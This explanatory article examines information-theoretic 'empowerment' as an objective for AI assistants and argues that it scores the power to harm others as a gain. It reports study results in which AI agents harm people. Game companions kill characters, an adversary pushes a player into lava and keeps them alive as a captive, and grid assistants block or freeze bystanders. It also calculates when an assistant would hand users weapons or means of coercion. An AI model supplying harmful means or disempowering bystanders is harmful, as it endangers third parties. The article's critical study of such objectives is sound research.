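# When AI Systems That Empower People Also Empower Them to Do Harm

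## What does it mean for an AI system to maximize human empowerment?

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much a person's choices can determine what happens next. The concept began in work on simulated organisms, which acted to increase their own empowerment. Some researchers have since proposed an AI system that would choose whatever actions leave the people around it with the most control over their future. The proposal is an alternative to value specification, which means telling the system, by rules, examples or learning, which outcomes are good or bad. An empowerment objective needs no such instruction because it is goal-agnostic, meaning that it depends only on what people could bring about and not on what they want. For the same reason, it scores a harmful outcome the same way as a harmless one.

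### Measuring influence in bits

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one quantity that could guide any organism. Sugar gives a bacterium more time and more places to go, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities, so each gains options. Counting the available actions does not measure this gain, because two actions can have the same result and the result of an action can vary. So they treated acting as communication, with the actions as the message sent and the later state as the message received. Empowerment is the most information that can get through.

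The unit comes from information theory. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Write H(S) for the uncertainty, in bits, about a later state S, and H(S | A) for the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which action A the person took. The difference is the mutual information between action and state:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

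Suppose a person has one switch for a red lamp and another for a green lamp, and presses each half the time. If the wiring works, anyone who sees which lamp is lit can tell which switch was pressed, so the mutual information between the switch and the lamp is 1 bit. If the wrong lamp lights one time in ten, the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits. If the lamps light at random, it is zero, even though the person still has two switches to press.

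Mutual information depends on how often the person happens to take each action. Klyubin and colleagues removed that dependence by taking the highest value that any pattern of action could produce, which engineers call the channel capacity. Over n steps, empowerment is

E = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

where Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, Sₜ₊ₙ is the state n steps later, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions for the sequence. In the 2005 definition the channel ends at the agent's own sensors, so influence that the agent cannot perceive counts for nothing. Later work on assistance mostly ends it at the state of the world.

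The formula is simpler when every action has exactly one outcome. Knowing the action then determines the state, so H(S | A) is zero and empowerment is the largest possible value of H(S), which occurs when all reachable states are equally likely. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive this value as the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct reachable states, so eight states give 3 bits and sixteen give 4. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze can step in four directions or stay put. Five steps allow 3,125 different sequences, but many of these end on the same square, so the agent can reach only 61 squares on an open floor (5.9 bits) and 11 in a long corridor (3.5 bits). Each additional state adds less empowerment than the one before, from a full bit for the second to about 0.0014 bits for the thousandth.

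Because empowerment is defined as a maximum, it describes what someone could do, whether or not they do it. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hiker. On the summit, with every trail open, the hiker has high *potential* empowerment, which is the channel capacity just defined. The hiker has high *effective* empowerment only when actually walking down different trails on different occasions, because this measures the mutual information that a particular way of behaving achieves. Effective empowerment is much easier to estimate, and the newer assistants use it.

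### Counting goals instead of states

A person can have a lot of influence that is useless to them. For example, a panel that lets someone set each of ten thousand pixels to black or white, but not open the door, gives them ten thousand bits of influence. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) therefore start from goals, defining a goal as any set of world states that a person might want to be in. The AI system has a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one, but no belief about which goal the person holds.

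For each goal they compute a capability C. If the goal already holds, C is 1. If it does not, C is the expected value of C one step later, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and it is zero if the process ends without success. C is thus the probability of attaining the goal, marked down for delay. With γ at 0.9, a goal that the person will certainly reach in three steps has a C of 0.73, and one that the person has an even chance of reaching in three steps has half that. Individual power adds up the capabilities:

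I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals on the list, and the exponent ζ is greater than 1; Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Ignoring delay, a person who can attain any one of eight goals for sure has 3 bits of power, the same figure as before. The exponent rewards reliability. Two sure goals give 1 bit, while four goals at even odds give 4 × 0.25 = 1 inside the logarithm, and so zero bits. Without the exponent the two cases would tie. (Heitzig and Potham go on to combine the power of many people into one score.)

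Heitzig and Potham's measure accounts for human error through its model of behavior, whereas channel capacity assumes people make the best possible use of their options. In a toy problem about menus, a system that maximizes channel capacity offers as many choices as it can. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, a longer menu also leads to more wrong picks, and the best length is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is higher for people who make fewer mistakes. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 items. In another of their examples, the person gives a wrong order one time in ten, and the system asks for confirmation once before acting, which a system maximizing channel capacity would have no reason to do.

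Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large: an assistant maximizing channel capacity can prefer an interface full of irrelevant controls to one that would let the person attain every goal on the list. They also examine an intermediate quantity, the information that events carry about which goal the person was pursuing. But if an interface is rewired so that every goal produces the wrong outcome, an observer can still work out the goal from the outcome, so this score stays the same while the chance of success drops to zero. In simulations of random one-step environments, the three scores correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of them is a safe objective by itself.

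Unlike channel capacity, individual power can't be measured unless someone supplies a list of goals. Heitzig and Potham concede that the list can distort the result, for instance if it splits one kind of goal into many variants but not another.

### Why leave out what people want?

The main reason is that people's actual goals are hard to determine. In an assistance game, the standard mathematical model of a helpful machine, the system treats the person's goals as unknown and infers them from behavior. Heitzig and Potham object that goals change and that behavior often fails to identify them, since different goals can lead to the same action. Wrong guesses cause problems in ordinary use. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant that writes a long block of code based on a mistaken assumption. The user accepts the code and then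 has to fix it. Asking first would avoid the error but interrupt the work. Training on people's approval carries another risk, because a system can learn to manipulate the people who give it.

The other reason is that having more options helps with most goals. Salge and colleagues use the example of a corkscrew. Most people immediately say it is better to own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't thought about when they might need it. Salge and colleagues hypothesize that maximizing empowerment is similarly useful preparation for a wide range of later tasks. They also warn that an empowerment maximizer will not go to the desired state if that state has few options.

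Ji and colleagues have proved part of the hypothesis. In a world with a finite number of states, the potential empowerment of a state guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to a task that arrives later, provided that the possible tasks are spread evenly in every direction. The guarantee fails in continuous worlds, where a state can have unlimited empowerment and offer almost no help with the task. It can also fail when some kinds of task are more likely than others, as is surely true of the things people want. The idea that more options help is therefore a sensible rule of thumb, but it has been proved only for a special case, and an assistant that relies on it is assuming that it holds for its user.

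### From robot laws to a theory of safe AI

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) applies the measure to robots that share space with people. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of 1942 forbid a robot to injure a human or allow one to come to harm, and then require it to obey orders and to protect itself. Salge and Polani object that such rules depend on words like "harm", whose meaning lawyers still dispute and a robot is far less equipped to interpret. They propose replacing each law with a channel capacity. Protection from harm becomes the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the human's own senses. Obedience becomes the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the robot's sensors, which is high when the robot stays within the human's influence and responds predictably. Self-preservation becomes the robot's own empowerment.

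In one simulation, a laser barrier blocks the human but cannot hurt the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, but only once the human is close enough to cross. A robot that acts to increase human empowerment will therefore step into the beam when the human is near enough to pass, without any instructions about lasers.

Tests in a video game revealed problems. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), Salge recalled that the computer-controlled companion at first avoided the player, because it modeled the player as acting at random, and such a player might shoot it. It also occasionally shot the player, since losing a few spare health points did not change what the player could do over the next two or three steps and so made no difference to the companion's objective. The researchers stopped this by making lost health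 reduce the player's abilities. The objective stayed goal-agnostic, but the researchers had to notice that the model left out the effects of injury and add them. Salge and Polani do not present their scheme as a sufficient account of ethical behavior, and they treat it as secondary to whatever job the robot has.

Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, makes a far larger claim, about AI at and beyond human level. The argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek much the same means, such as knowledge, wealth, health and influence. Cannell holds that at least one of four statements must be true:

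- Instrumental convergence toward empowerment is false in realistic environments.
- Approximate empowerment is not a useful motivation for advanced AI.
- Advanced AI will not learn models of itself and others.
- A selfish AI and an altruistic one differ only in whose empowerment they maximize.

Cannell rejects the first three and accepts the fourth. On this view, a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values: "It simply needs to empower us." Cannell adds that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to drift as people change, so locking today's version of them into a machine could be disastrous.

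Cannell answers most technical objections by saying that they would apply equally to an AI seeking power for itself. This is a fair answer to doubts about whether a system that empowers people could work, but it leaves open whether people would be glad of the result. Even if nearly everyone wants more power, showing that it is safe to give it to them takes a further argument, because a person who wants power may use it to harm others.

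### Assistants built on the idea

The first working assistants of this kind operated mostly in grid worlds and simple games. Du and colleagues (2020) estimated a user's empowerment by simulating random sequences of actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) trained assistants to expand the set of states that another agent could reach. By Cannell's account, one of these assistants opened doors for a leader without knowing the leader's goal, but got in the leader's way when it planned only a few steps ahead. Myers and colleagues (2024) used effective empowerment, which a neural network can learn to estimate at larger scale.

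Ellis and colleagues applied the approach to language models that help people write code. They reason that predictable code carries little information about where a program is heading, so a programmer exercises little empowerment by typing it. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop at the first real decision. To train it, they cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to score how predictable the text after each cut was. The assistant then learned to produce the longest continuation whose likelihood stayed above a set threshold.

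In a blind test, eighteen programmers compared the new assistant with a baseline that wrote up to 20 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and 78% said they would rather use the new assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with the baseline's 333, and the programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the baseline's. They did not rate its suggestions as significantly more relevant. In a separate test, another language model played the programmer, and its success rate on hard problems was on average 192% higher with the new assistant than with a conventionally fine-tuned one.

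These results are good evidence that people like an assistant that leaves the decisions to them. They are less direct evidence about empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it, because the method estimates an upper limit on the empowerment in the programmer's next few words and doesn't model what the finished program could do in the world. The tasks were also all competition puzzles.

Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximizes the full quantity at scale in complex continuous environments, and Heitzig and Potham analyze only small worked models. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that the designers of earlier assistants either studied one assistant with one simulated user or assumed that the user and any bystanders (other people the assistant affects) were adversaries.

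## Why does a measure of empowerment count the power to do harm?

A measure of empowerment counts harmful abilities because it depends on how many outcomes a person can choose between, not on what those outcomes are. Heitzig and Potham require this explicitly in their Neutrality axiom, under which a person's power depends only on how attainable the possible goals are. Suppose someone would certainly succeed if they tried to cure a patient, and would have a 50% chance of success if they tried to poison the same patient. If those two chances were swapped, the person would be exactly as powerful.

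Another axiom requires power to rise whenever one goal becomes easier to attain and the rest stay as they were. A new ability to do damage therefore raises the score unless it makes another goal harder to attain. Channel capacity behaves similarly. Its formula contains only probabilities, so renaming the states doesn't change it. Adding an action can't lower it, because the person could always ignore that action.

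### Three lamps and a neighbor's house

A person with three lamps, each of which can be on or off, can produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes, or 3 bits of empowerment. If the person also gains a reliable means of burning down the neighbor's house, each of the eight lamp settings can go with a standing house or a burned one, which makes 16 outcomes, or 4 bits. A fourth lamp would also make 16 outcomes, so the means of arson and the harmless lamp each add 1 bit.

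This assumes that the fire doesn't affect the lamps. If it cut the power to the whole street, the person could bring about only nine outcomes (eight lamp settings with the house standing, and one dark street with the house burned down). The gain would still be positive, but only 0.17 bits.

The amount of damage doesn't affect the score. Being able to either destroy a city or spare it adds 1 bit, because there are two possible outcomes. Finer control adds more. A person who can burn or spare each of ten houses separately gains 10 bits. Reliability also raises the score. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, with the exponent at 2 and ignoring delay, a method of arson that works half the time adds 0.32 bits, and one that works nine times out of ten adds 0.86. Favoring reliability is sensible for everyday tools such as door handles, but the measure also favors it in weapons.

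Destructive options also tend to require little time or money. The economist Thomas Schelling observes in the preface to *Arms and Influence* (1966), reproduced in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), that a house takes several man-years to build, while any young delinquent with the price of a box of matches can burn it in an hour. The delinquent and a builder who owns an empty lot can each choose between a house and no house, so by a simple count of outcomes both have 1 bit of empowerment. But if the measure discounts delayed outcomes by a factor of 0.9 a year and building takes three years, the builder's choice is worth about 0.61 bits, while the delinquent's is worth almost a full bit.

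### Having a weapon and using it

Potential empowerment counts options whether or not anyone uses them. In Salge and Polani's example, an agent near a cliff may prefer a spot from which it could jump, because jumping is one more option. But it won't jump if the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back.

The example is reassuring because the agent that has the option also decides whether to take it. An assistant that hands someone matches decides only whether that person can start a fire. The person is not trying to maximize empowerment and may have their own reasons to start one.

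Heitzig and Potham's measure also counts abilities a person never uses, because it covers every goal on the list. Having the matches raises the score of someone who would never burn down a house as much as it raises the score of an arsonist who can use them equally well.

Effective empowerment, by contrast, depends on what the person actually does. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* illustrates it with two agents in locked rooms, and counts the one who has a key as more empowered even if it never leaves. Strictly, this is true only of potential empowerment, because an unused key, like unused matches, adds nothing to effective empowerment.

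That doesn't make effective empowerment any safer. Someone who burns the house one time in a hundred gets about 0.08 bits from the matches. Someone who burns it half the time gets the maximum of 1 bit, because their choices make the most difference to what happens.

### Refusing to help

Suppose that an assistant can either supply the matches, which gives its user 4 bits, or refuse, which leaves the user with 3. An assistant that maximizes its user's empowerment will supply them without waiting for a request. By its measure, refusing leaves the user with 1 bit less, the same loss as refusing to install the fourth lamp or taking away matches that the user already owns. If the assistant has time either to install the lamp or to provide a device that can burn any combination of three houses, it will choose the device, because the device adds 3 bits and the lamp adds 1.

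The same holds for any tools, knowledge or access that let a person seriously harm others or cause irreversible collective damage. If they widen what the user can bring about, the assistant has a reason to provide them.

A goal-agnostic system does not take the user's plans into account, even when the user states them. A shopkeeper who overhears a customer planning an arson can refuse to sell the matches, but the system would treat that customer the same as someone who wants to light a stove.

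Heitzig and Potham recommend a probabilistic rule rather than strict maximization. Each extra bit in the long-term score multiplies an action's relative probability by a fixed factor. An assistant following this rule would supply the matches less consistently, but supplying them would still be the more likely choice if it scored higher. They expect their full system to be less likely to supply them, because its score also covers the person's later power and everyone else's power.

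### Companions that kill for the player

Helping one person can also mean attacking another. Asimov's first law protects every human being, but Salge and Polani's replacement covers only the robot's partner. They list removing threats that would kill or maim the partner, or even just restrict the partner's movement, as a desirable result. The threats in their examples are a laser beam and some video game enemies, so they do not have to say what the robot should do about a human who threatens the partner.

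Salge and Polani consider a case in which a robot must either scratch one person or allow the destruction of every robot on Earth, all of them peaceful. Asimov's laws would forbid the scratch. Salge and Polani are inclined to accept the scratch, and suggest that a long enough calculation of human empowerment would agree with them, since the surviving robots could prevent many worse injuries. That is sensible for a scratch, but the measure sets no limit on how serious an injury a system may trade for future power.

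The video game comes from Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*. (An NPC, or non-player character, is a character that the computer controls.) A player crosses a dungeon with a companion, while enemies chase and shoot whichever of the two is closer. On each turn the companion picks the action with the highest expected value of this sum:

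0.5 × the player's empowerment + 0.2 × its own empowerment + 0.3 × its influence on what the player perceives

In one scenario, an enemy is about to shoot the player, and the companion is facing the enemy. Although nobody programmed it to fight, the companion kills the enemy as long as the player's empowerment has a weight above zero. It does so whatever the other two weights are, and even when the enemy is no danger to the companion.

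In another scenario, enemies threaten the player and the companion at once. The companion dodges its own attacker and lets the player take a hit. It then kills the player's attacker before that enemy can kill the player, and eventually kills its own attacker too. If the player starts one hit from death, the companion sacrifices itself to save the player.

Players would presumably welcome a companion that kills their enemies. CORDIS's *Games that auto create content including non player character behaviour*, a European Commission summary of the research, quotes Salge describing the companion's motivations as staying alive, helping the player and sustaining the player's empowerment. The formula leaves out the enemies' empowerment, so it does not penalize killing them. It also does not distinguish enemies from other characters. A harmless character standing in a corridor also reduces the number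 of squares the player can reach, so the companion could gain by shooting that character too, although Guckelsberger and colleagues did not test such a case. They suggest that game designers could add a list of illegal behaviors on top of the formula.

### Power over other people

People who can do harm often get what they want without doing any. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argues that brute force succeeds when someone uses it, while the power to hurt is most successful when held in reserve. The threat of damage still to come makes people give in.

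A measure of empowerment counts the threat as a gain for the person making it. Suppose the neighbor has to decide whether to sell a field, whether to close a footpath and whether to testify in court. If the neighbor is frightened enough to obey, the person with the matches controls all three decisions, having previously had no say in any of them. That adds 3 bits, while the fire itself added only 1 bit. Even if the neighbor disobeys one time in ten, the three decisions together add about 1.6 bits. The gain would be the same if the neighbor were doing a friend a favor, because the measure doesn't depend on why people comply.

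Control over others has long been part of the idea of empowerment. Salge and Polani include becoming the leader of a gang among the drives that empowerment was meant to unify. They also describe control over any shared part of the world as a limited resource, because if one agent has full control of it, the other has none. The neighbor therefore loses the bits that the person gains from threats.

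Whether an assistant would count this gain depends on its model of other people. Salge and Polani point out that the usual calculation of channel capacity fixes a person's whole sequence of actions in advance. A threat is a plan to react to what someone else does, so the calculation can miss it unless the model already predicts that the neighbor will give in to demands. Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for people who react, but they leave the question of how one person can influence what others are able to achieve to future research.

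A second game experiment shows an AI system gaining empowerment from control over someone else. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) turned the companion into an adversary that raised its own empowerment and lowered the player's, with equal weight on each. They put both characters on a platform surrounded by lava, which takes one of the player's four health points per turn. When the adversary could push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every way back.

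The researchers then gave the adversary the ability to heal the player. It still pushed the player in. But when the player was close to death, it healed the player just enough to survive but not enough to get back to the platform. Guckelsberger and colleagues explain that the adversary can exercise control over a living player, which adds to its own empowerment. When they reduced the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, the adversary let the player die.

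The designers had made the adversary hostile by subtracting the player's empowerment from its score, but they had not told it to take a prisoner. It did that because of the positive part of the formula, which rewards it for increasing its own empowerment. An assistant uses the same measure when it increases its user's empowerment.

### Where the damage shows up

An assistant that gives people more power can contribute to three kinds of harm:

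- **Harm to oneself.** A user takes a dangerous drug and loses the ability to do other things. This loss reduces the user's own later empowerment, so an assistant that looks ahead can, in principle, take it into account.
- **Harm to particular others.** A user burns down the neighbor's house. The loss falls on the neighbor, and an assistant that counts only its user's empowerment leaves it out.
- **Irreversible collective damage.** A user releases an engineered virus, or poisons a region's groundwater for good. Everyone loses options, including the user, but the losses may come late and nobody can reverse them.

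Empowering a user can harm particular other people even when no weapon is involved and the user means no harm. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work. The assistant can cause this harm without aiming to or detecting it. In the paper's model, the assistant maximizes only the user's empowerment, and the researchers measure the bystander's loss separately.

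To account for collective damage, the assistant must also look far enough ahead. Salge and Polani say that a robot with a short time horizon can stop a bullet, but would need a far longer one to handle choices that restrict people now and benefit them later. They compare such choices to environmental laws, which limit what people may do today to prevent future damage. If the calculation stopped before anyone fell ill, it would count releasing a virus as just one more option.

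### Is neutrality a flaw or the point?

Defenders of the approach reply that the measure is meant to be neutral, because any list of bad outcomes reflects the values of whoever wrote it. Heitzig and Potham want to rely on what an AI system can infer from the structure of its world model, such as which actions lead to which states. They think an approach based on values would require the system to understand far more about what those states mean. They add that approaches based on people's freedoms need a list of fundamental capabilities, which is hard to draw up.

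This argument is serious because even a rule against burning houses would need exceptions for demolishing a condemned building or training firefighters, and those exceptions depend on ownership, consent and purpose. A government could also add joining a union or leaving a religion to a list of forbidden outcomes, whereas an assistant that makes no judgments about outcomes has no such list to edit.

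But treating all outcomes alike is a judgment too. It makes the ability to burn down a house worth as much as a lamp switch, and the neighbor would surely disagree. (Philosophers also dispute whether the freedom to do wrong has any value at all.)

The measure is also less neutral than it looks, because somebody has to decide which outcomes it distinguishes. Salge and Polani acknowledge that choosing a person's sensors in the model amounts to deciding which differences in the world are relevant. If the person in the model can't perceive the neighbor's house, having the means to burn it adds nothing to their measured empowerment.

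Designers can also decide whether the ability to do a particular harm counts as power when they write the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham require every state of the world to belong to at least one goal, but a single broad goal could include both the standing house and the burned one. The ability to burn the house would then add no power, and the formula would still satisfy every axiom.

Heitzig and Potham also mention a compromise, in which the system learns what a person is likely to want and gives those goals more weight. Suppose it assumes a one in a thousand chance that someone wants the neighbor's house burned, and otherwise that they want it left standing. The matches would then add only about 0.0014 bits instead of 1, so the system would be less inclined to give them to most people. But if it learned that a particular user was 90% likely to want the fire, the matches would be worth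 3.3 bits to that user, and the system would be more inclined to provide them.

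## Does counting other people's power remove the problem?

Counting other people's power reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the score includes the power of people who might get hurt as well as the user's, the assistant has a reason to withhold a weapon. The strength of that reason depends on the weights the designer chose, how likely the user is to use the weapon, and whether the score still includes people after they die.

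### When only the user counts

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, which first appeared in November 2025 as *When Empowerment Disempowers*, measures what happens to a bystander whom the assistant leaves out. The setting is a 5 × 5 grid with walls, movable boxes and two simulated people, a user and a bystander. Each person walks toward a goal square, earns one point for reaching it, and then gets a new goal elsewhere. Neither person's points depend on the other's, but a box in the way stops either of them.

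The researchers tested four types of assistant. Two stand on the grid and can move only the boxes next to them, one by pushing or pulling and the other only by pushing. The remaining two have no body and can move any box on the grid, and one of them can also freeze the bystander for four time steps.

For each type, the researchers generated 100 layouts and trained assistants with two objectives. Under the first, the assistant maximizes the user's effective empowerment and has no information about anyone's goal. Under the second, called goal inference, it tries to maximize the user's chance of reaching their current goal. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that picks its actions at random.

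With the empowerment objective, this happened in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on the type of assistant. With goal inference, it happened in 49% to 96%. Assistants that pursued what the user wanted harmed bystanders more often than assistants that ignored it, so being goal-agnostic can't be the main cause of the harm. Both objectives leave the bystander out, and learning the user's goals doesn't correct that. Greater ability did not always make an assistant more harmful, since the rates changed with the objective even on the same layouts.

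The percentages come from one kind of layout, so they are weak evidence of how often assistants would harm bystanders elsewhere. The program that generated the layouts starts the user in a spot with few exits, puts boxes around the user, and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's shortest route. As a result, the user always needs help and the bystander always starts with a clear path that could be blocked. The estimate of empowerment is also rough, because it covers only one deliberate action followed by random moves and records only the square where the person ends up.

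### Blocking, freezing and leaving things in the way

In one layout, the user is stuck in a corner and the bystander needs a narrow hallway. The assistant frees the user by pushing a box to the right, which blocks the bystander from the hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without touching the box. This assistant can also pull the box, so it could reopen the hallway once the user is free, but it never does because that wouldn't raise its score.

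The assistant that could only push helped its user less than the one that could also pull, but it disempowered the bystander about as much. Taking abilities away from an assistant is therefore an unreliable way to protect bystanders.

The assistant with the freezing ability is the clearest case. Its objective did not mention the bystander, but it froze the bystander more and more often during training. As it did, the user's empowerment rose, because a frozen bystander can't get in the way, and the bystander's empowerment fell.

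The researchers also prove a theorem about when such damage must occur. Some of an assistant's actions raise the user's present and future empowerment while lowering the bystander's. If the assistant takes these actions more often than the reference assistant does, and the bystander's total loss from them exceeds any gains elsewhere, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. Suppose the assistant takes five extra actions of this kind, each lowering the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, and the bystander gains at most 0.6 bits from everything else. The bystander is at least 0.4 bits worse off. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, and it does not predict how often the condition will hold. But it shows that the damage can occur even when the two people's goals don't conflict.

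### Adding the bystander to the score

An obvious remedy is to include the bystander's empowerment in the objective. In *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, a conference abstract from the same project, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) give home care as a reason for wanting a remedy, because a machine that makes someone who needs care more independent may get in the way of relatives and caregivers in the same house. They report that versions of empowerment covering several people let an assistant empower one person without harming another.

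The longer paper tests the simplest version, a joint objective that adds the user's empowerment to the bystander's with equal weight. The researchers took one grid and made 110 variants of it by moving the goals and a key that each person had to collect first. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. (In the other four the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it with the box.)

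The joint objective largely worked in those 106 layouts, although the researchers had expected it to fail. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also earned more points, while the user earned significantly fewer than with an assistant devoted only to the user. In the layout the researchers examined most closely, both people still did better than with an assistant acting at random.

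Someone who pays for an assistant may see the user's loss as a defect. The researchers suggest that an assistant that accepts this loss may be better aligned with the interests of society, and they leave open whose interests it should serve. They also note that the approach is limited in practice because the assistant has to know what each bystander can do, which is a lot to assume in a crowd of strangers.

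In all of these experiments, the assistant itself does the harm. The user and the bystander can only walk around and cannot injure each other, so the study does not test what happens when an assistant gives people the means to do harm. When an assistant blocks a hallway, the bystander loses options at once, and any score that includes the bystander reflects the loss. If the assistant instead gives the user a weapon, the user gains options at once but the bystander loses them only if the user attacks, so calculating the score means weighing a certain gain against a possible loss.

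### A score that favors the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham have a more elaborate way of counting everyone. Their aggregate power, one score that combines the power of many people, is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over all the people, I is a person's individual power in bits, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly inequality lowers the score.

Each person adds one term to the sum, 2^(−ξI), which can be thought of as the person's shortfall and gets smaller as they get more powerful. With ξ at 1, someone with 0 bits has a shortfall of 1, and each additional bit halves it. The formula adds up the shortfalls, takes the logarithm and reverses the sign, so a smaller total gives a higher score. Two people with 3 bits each have shortfalls of 1/8, which add up to 1/4, so the score P is 2 bits.

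If one of them had 5 bits and the other had 1, the joint objective from the grid experiments would give the same result, because the total would still be 6 bits. Heitzig and Potham's score would fall from 2 bits to 0.91. In this unequal pair, one more bit would reduce the total shortfall by 1/4 if it went to the weaker person, but by only 1/64 if it went to the stronger.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. Under Anonymity, only the distribution of power matters, so swapping a nurse's power with a convicted arsonist's would leave P unchanged. Under Disempowerment Focus, adding a person with unlimited power to the population also leaves P unchanged. They then need only one of two further axioms, as either leads to the same formula. The first requires P to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. The second requires that some losses of power be too large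 for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset.

One consequence is Corollary 4.1. Suppose that k + 1 people have 1 bit of power each, which is a single yes-or-no choice, and that one of them loses it. If k is no more than 2^ξ − 1, no increase in the power of the other k can make up for that loss. Before the loss, the k + 1 people have a total shortfall of at most 1. Afterwards, the total is more than 1, because the shortfall of the person with no choices left is 1 alone and the others still add to it, however powerful they become.

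With ξ at 1, k is 1, so a person's last choice is safe from a trade with one other person. It is not safe from a trade with two. Three people with 1 bit each have a total shortfall of 1.5. If one of them drops to 0 bits while the other two rise to 3 bits each, the total falls to 1.25 and the score improves. Raising ξ to 2 protects the choice against three others. Protecting it against eight billion others would take a ξ of about 33, and the score would then depend on almost nothing except the power of the very weakest people. (A guaranteed minimum for each person would prevent such trades at any ξ, but that would be a harm constraint on top of the score.)

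In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the theory, Heitzig and Potham (2025) set ξ at 1 because it protects a person's last choice in this way. They also calculate that, when people have many options, taking one from someone can be offset by giving two more to someone with just as many, or five more to someone with twice as many. In the later paper, they accept that this much aversion to inequality might seem extreme, and defend it on the grounds that individuals have certain minimal rights.

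The aversion to inequality does not always lead to equal shares. Heitzig and Potham's system would normally split a resource evenly between two people, but in one of their examples a person's power in bits is the square of the share they receive. Half of the resource is worth 0.25 bits, while all of it is worth 1 bit. With ξ at 1, the system therefore gives everything to one person, because that leaves a total shortfall of 1.5, compared with about 1.68 for an equal split.

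Still, the formula is a large improvement when a loss is certain. If ξ is 1 and two people start with equal power, no gain for one can make up for the other losing a whole bit, however powerful they both are. In the example of the person who uses matches to frighten a neighbor, suppose both start with 3 bits and the threat transfers all three of the neighbor's decisions to the person with the matches. That person's measured power doubles, but the aggregate power score falls from 2 bits to slightly below zero. An assistant that foresaw this would have a strong reason to withhold the matches.

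### A weapon that the user might not use

Heitzig and Potham briefly discuss what such a system would do with a weapon that may never hurt anyone. If the system can give someone the means to harm themselves, they expect it to weigh the temporary gain in power against the loss that may follow, and to provide the means only if the person will most probably not use them. They add that the system will be even less likely to provide the means to harm others, because of its aversion to inequality. They offer both predictions without formal analysis. The 2025 paper discusses only self-harm.

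Their formula is simple enough to check the prediction about harm to others in a small case. Neither paper contains this calculation. Suppose that a user and a bystander have 3 bits each. The assistant can supply a weapon that raises the user to 4 bits and, if the user fires it, leaves the bystander with 0. Heitzig and Potham's long-term score has two more settings, η for aversion to uneven power over time and ρ for aversion to uncertainty. With both of these at 1, with ξ at 1 and with only one period to consider, the better action is the one with the lower expected total shortfall:

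- **The assistant refuses.** The total is 1/8 + 1/8, or 4/16.
- **The assistant supplies the weapon and the user doesn't fire it.** The total is 1/16 + 1/8, or 3/16.
- **The assistant supplies the weapon and the user fires it.** The total is 1/16 + 1, or 17/16.

If p is the chance that the user fires, supplying the weapon gives an expected total of 3/16 + p × 14/16. That is lower than 4/16 when p is below 1/14, or about 7%. The assistant's estimate of p comes from its model of how the user behaves.

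An assistant that counted only its user's power would supply the weapon at any value of p. One that simply added up the bits, like the joint objective in the grid experiments, would supply it whenever p was below one third. Heitzig and Potham's formula is much stricter than either. But a 7% chance of killing someone is still a very large risk to take for one more binary choice, and the formula would allow it even if nobody needed the weapon.

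Designers can make the rule stricter. Raising ξ to 2 lowers the threshold to 1/84, or about 1.2%. Leaving ξ at 1 and raising either η or ρ to 2 lowers it to 1/40, or 2.5%, because the worst outcome then counts for more. No setting lowers the threshold to zero, so a sufficiently trustworthy user always gets the weapon. That may be right for a kitchen knife, which can be used as a weapon but which nearly everyone can be trusted with.

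The number of possible victims makes a much bigger difference, so the protection is strong against mass weapons but weak against ordinary ones. If firing the weapon would take n bystanders from 3 bits each to 0, the threshold with ξ at 1 is 1/(14n). That is 1 in 1,400 for a bomb that would kill a hundred people. For an engineered virus that would kill a million, it is 1 in 14 million, and few people could persuade a careful assistant that they are safer than that.

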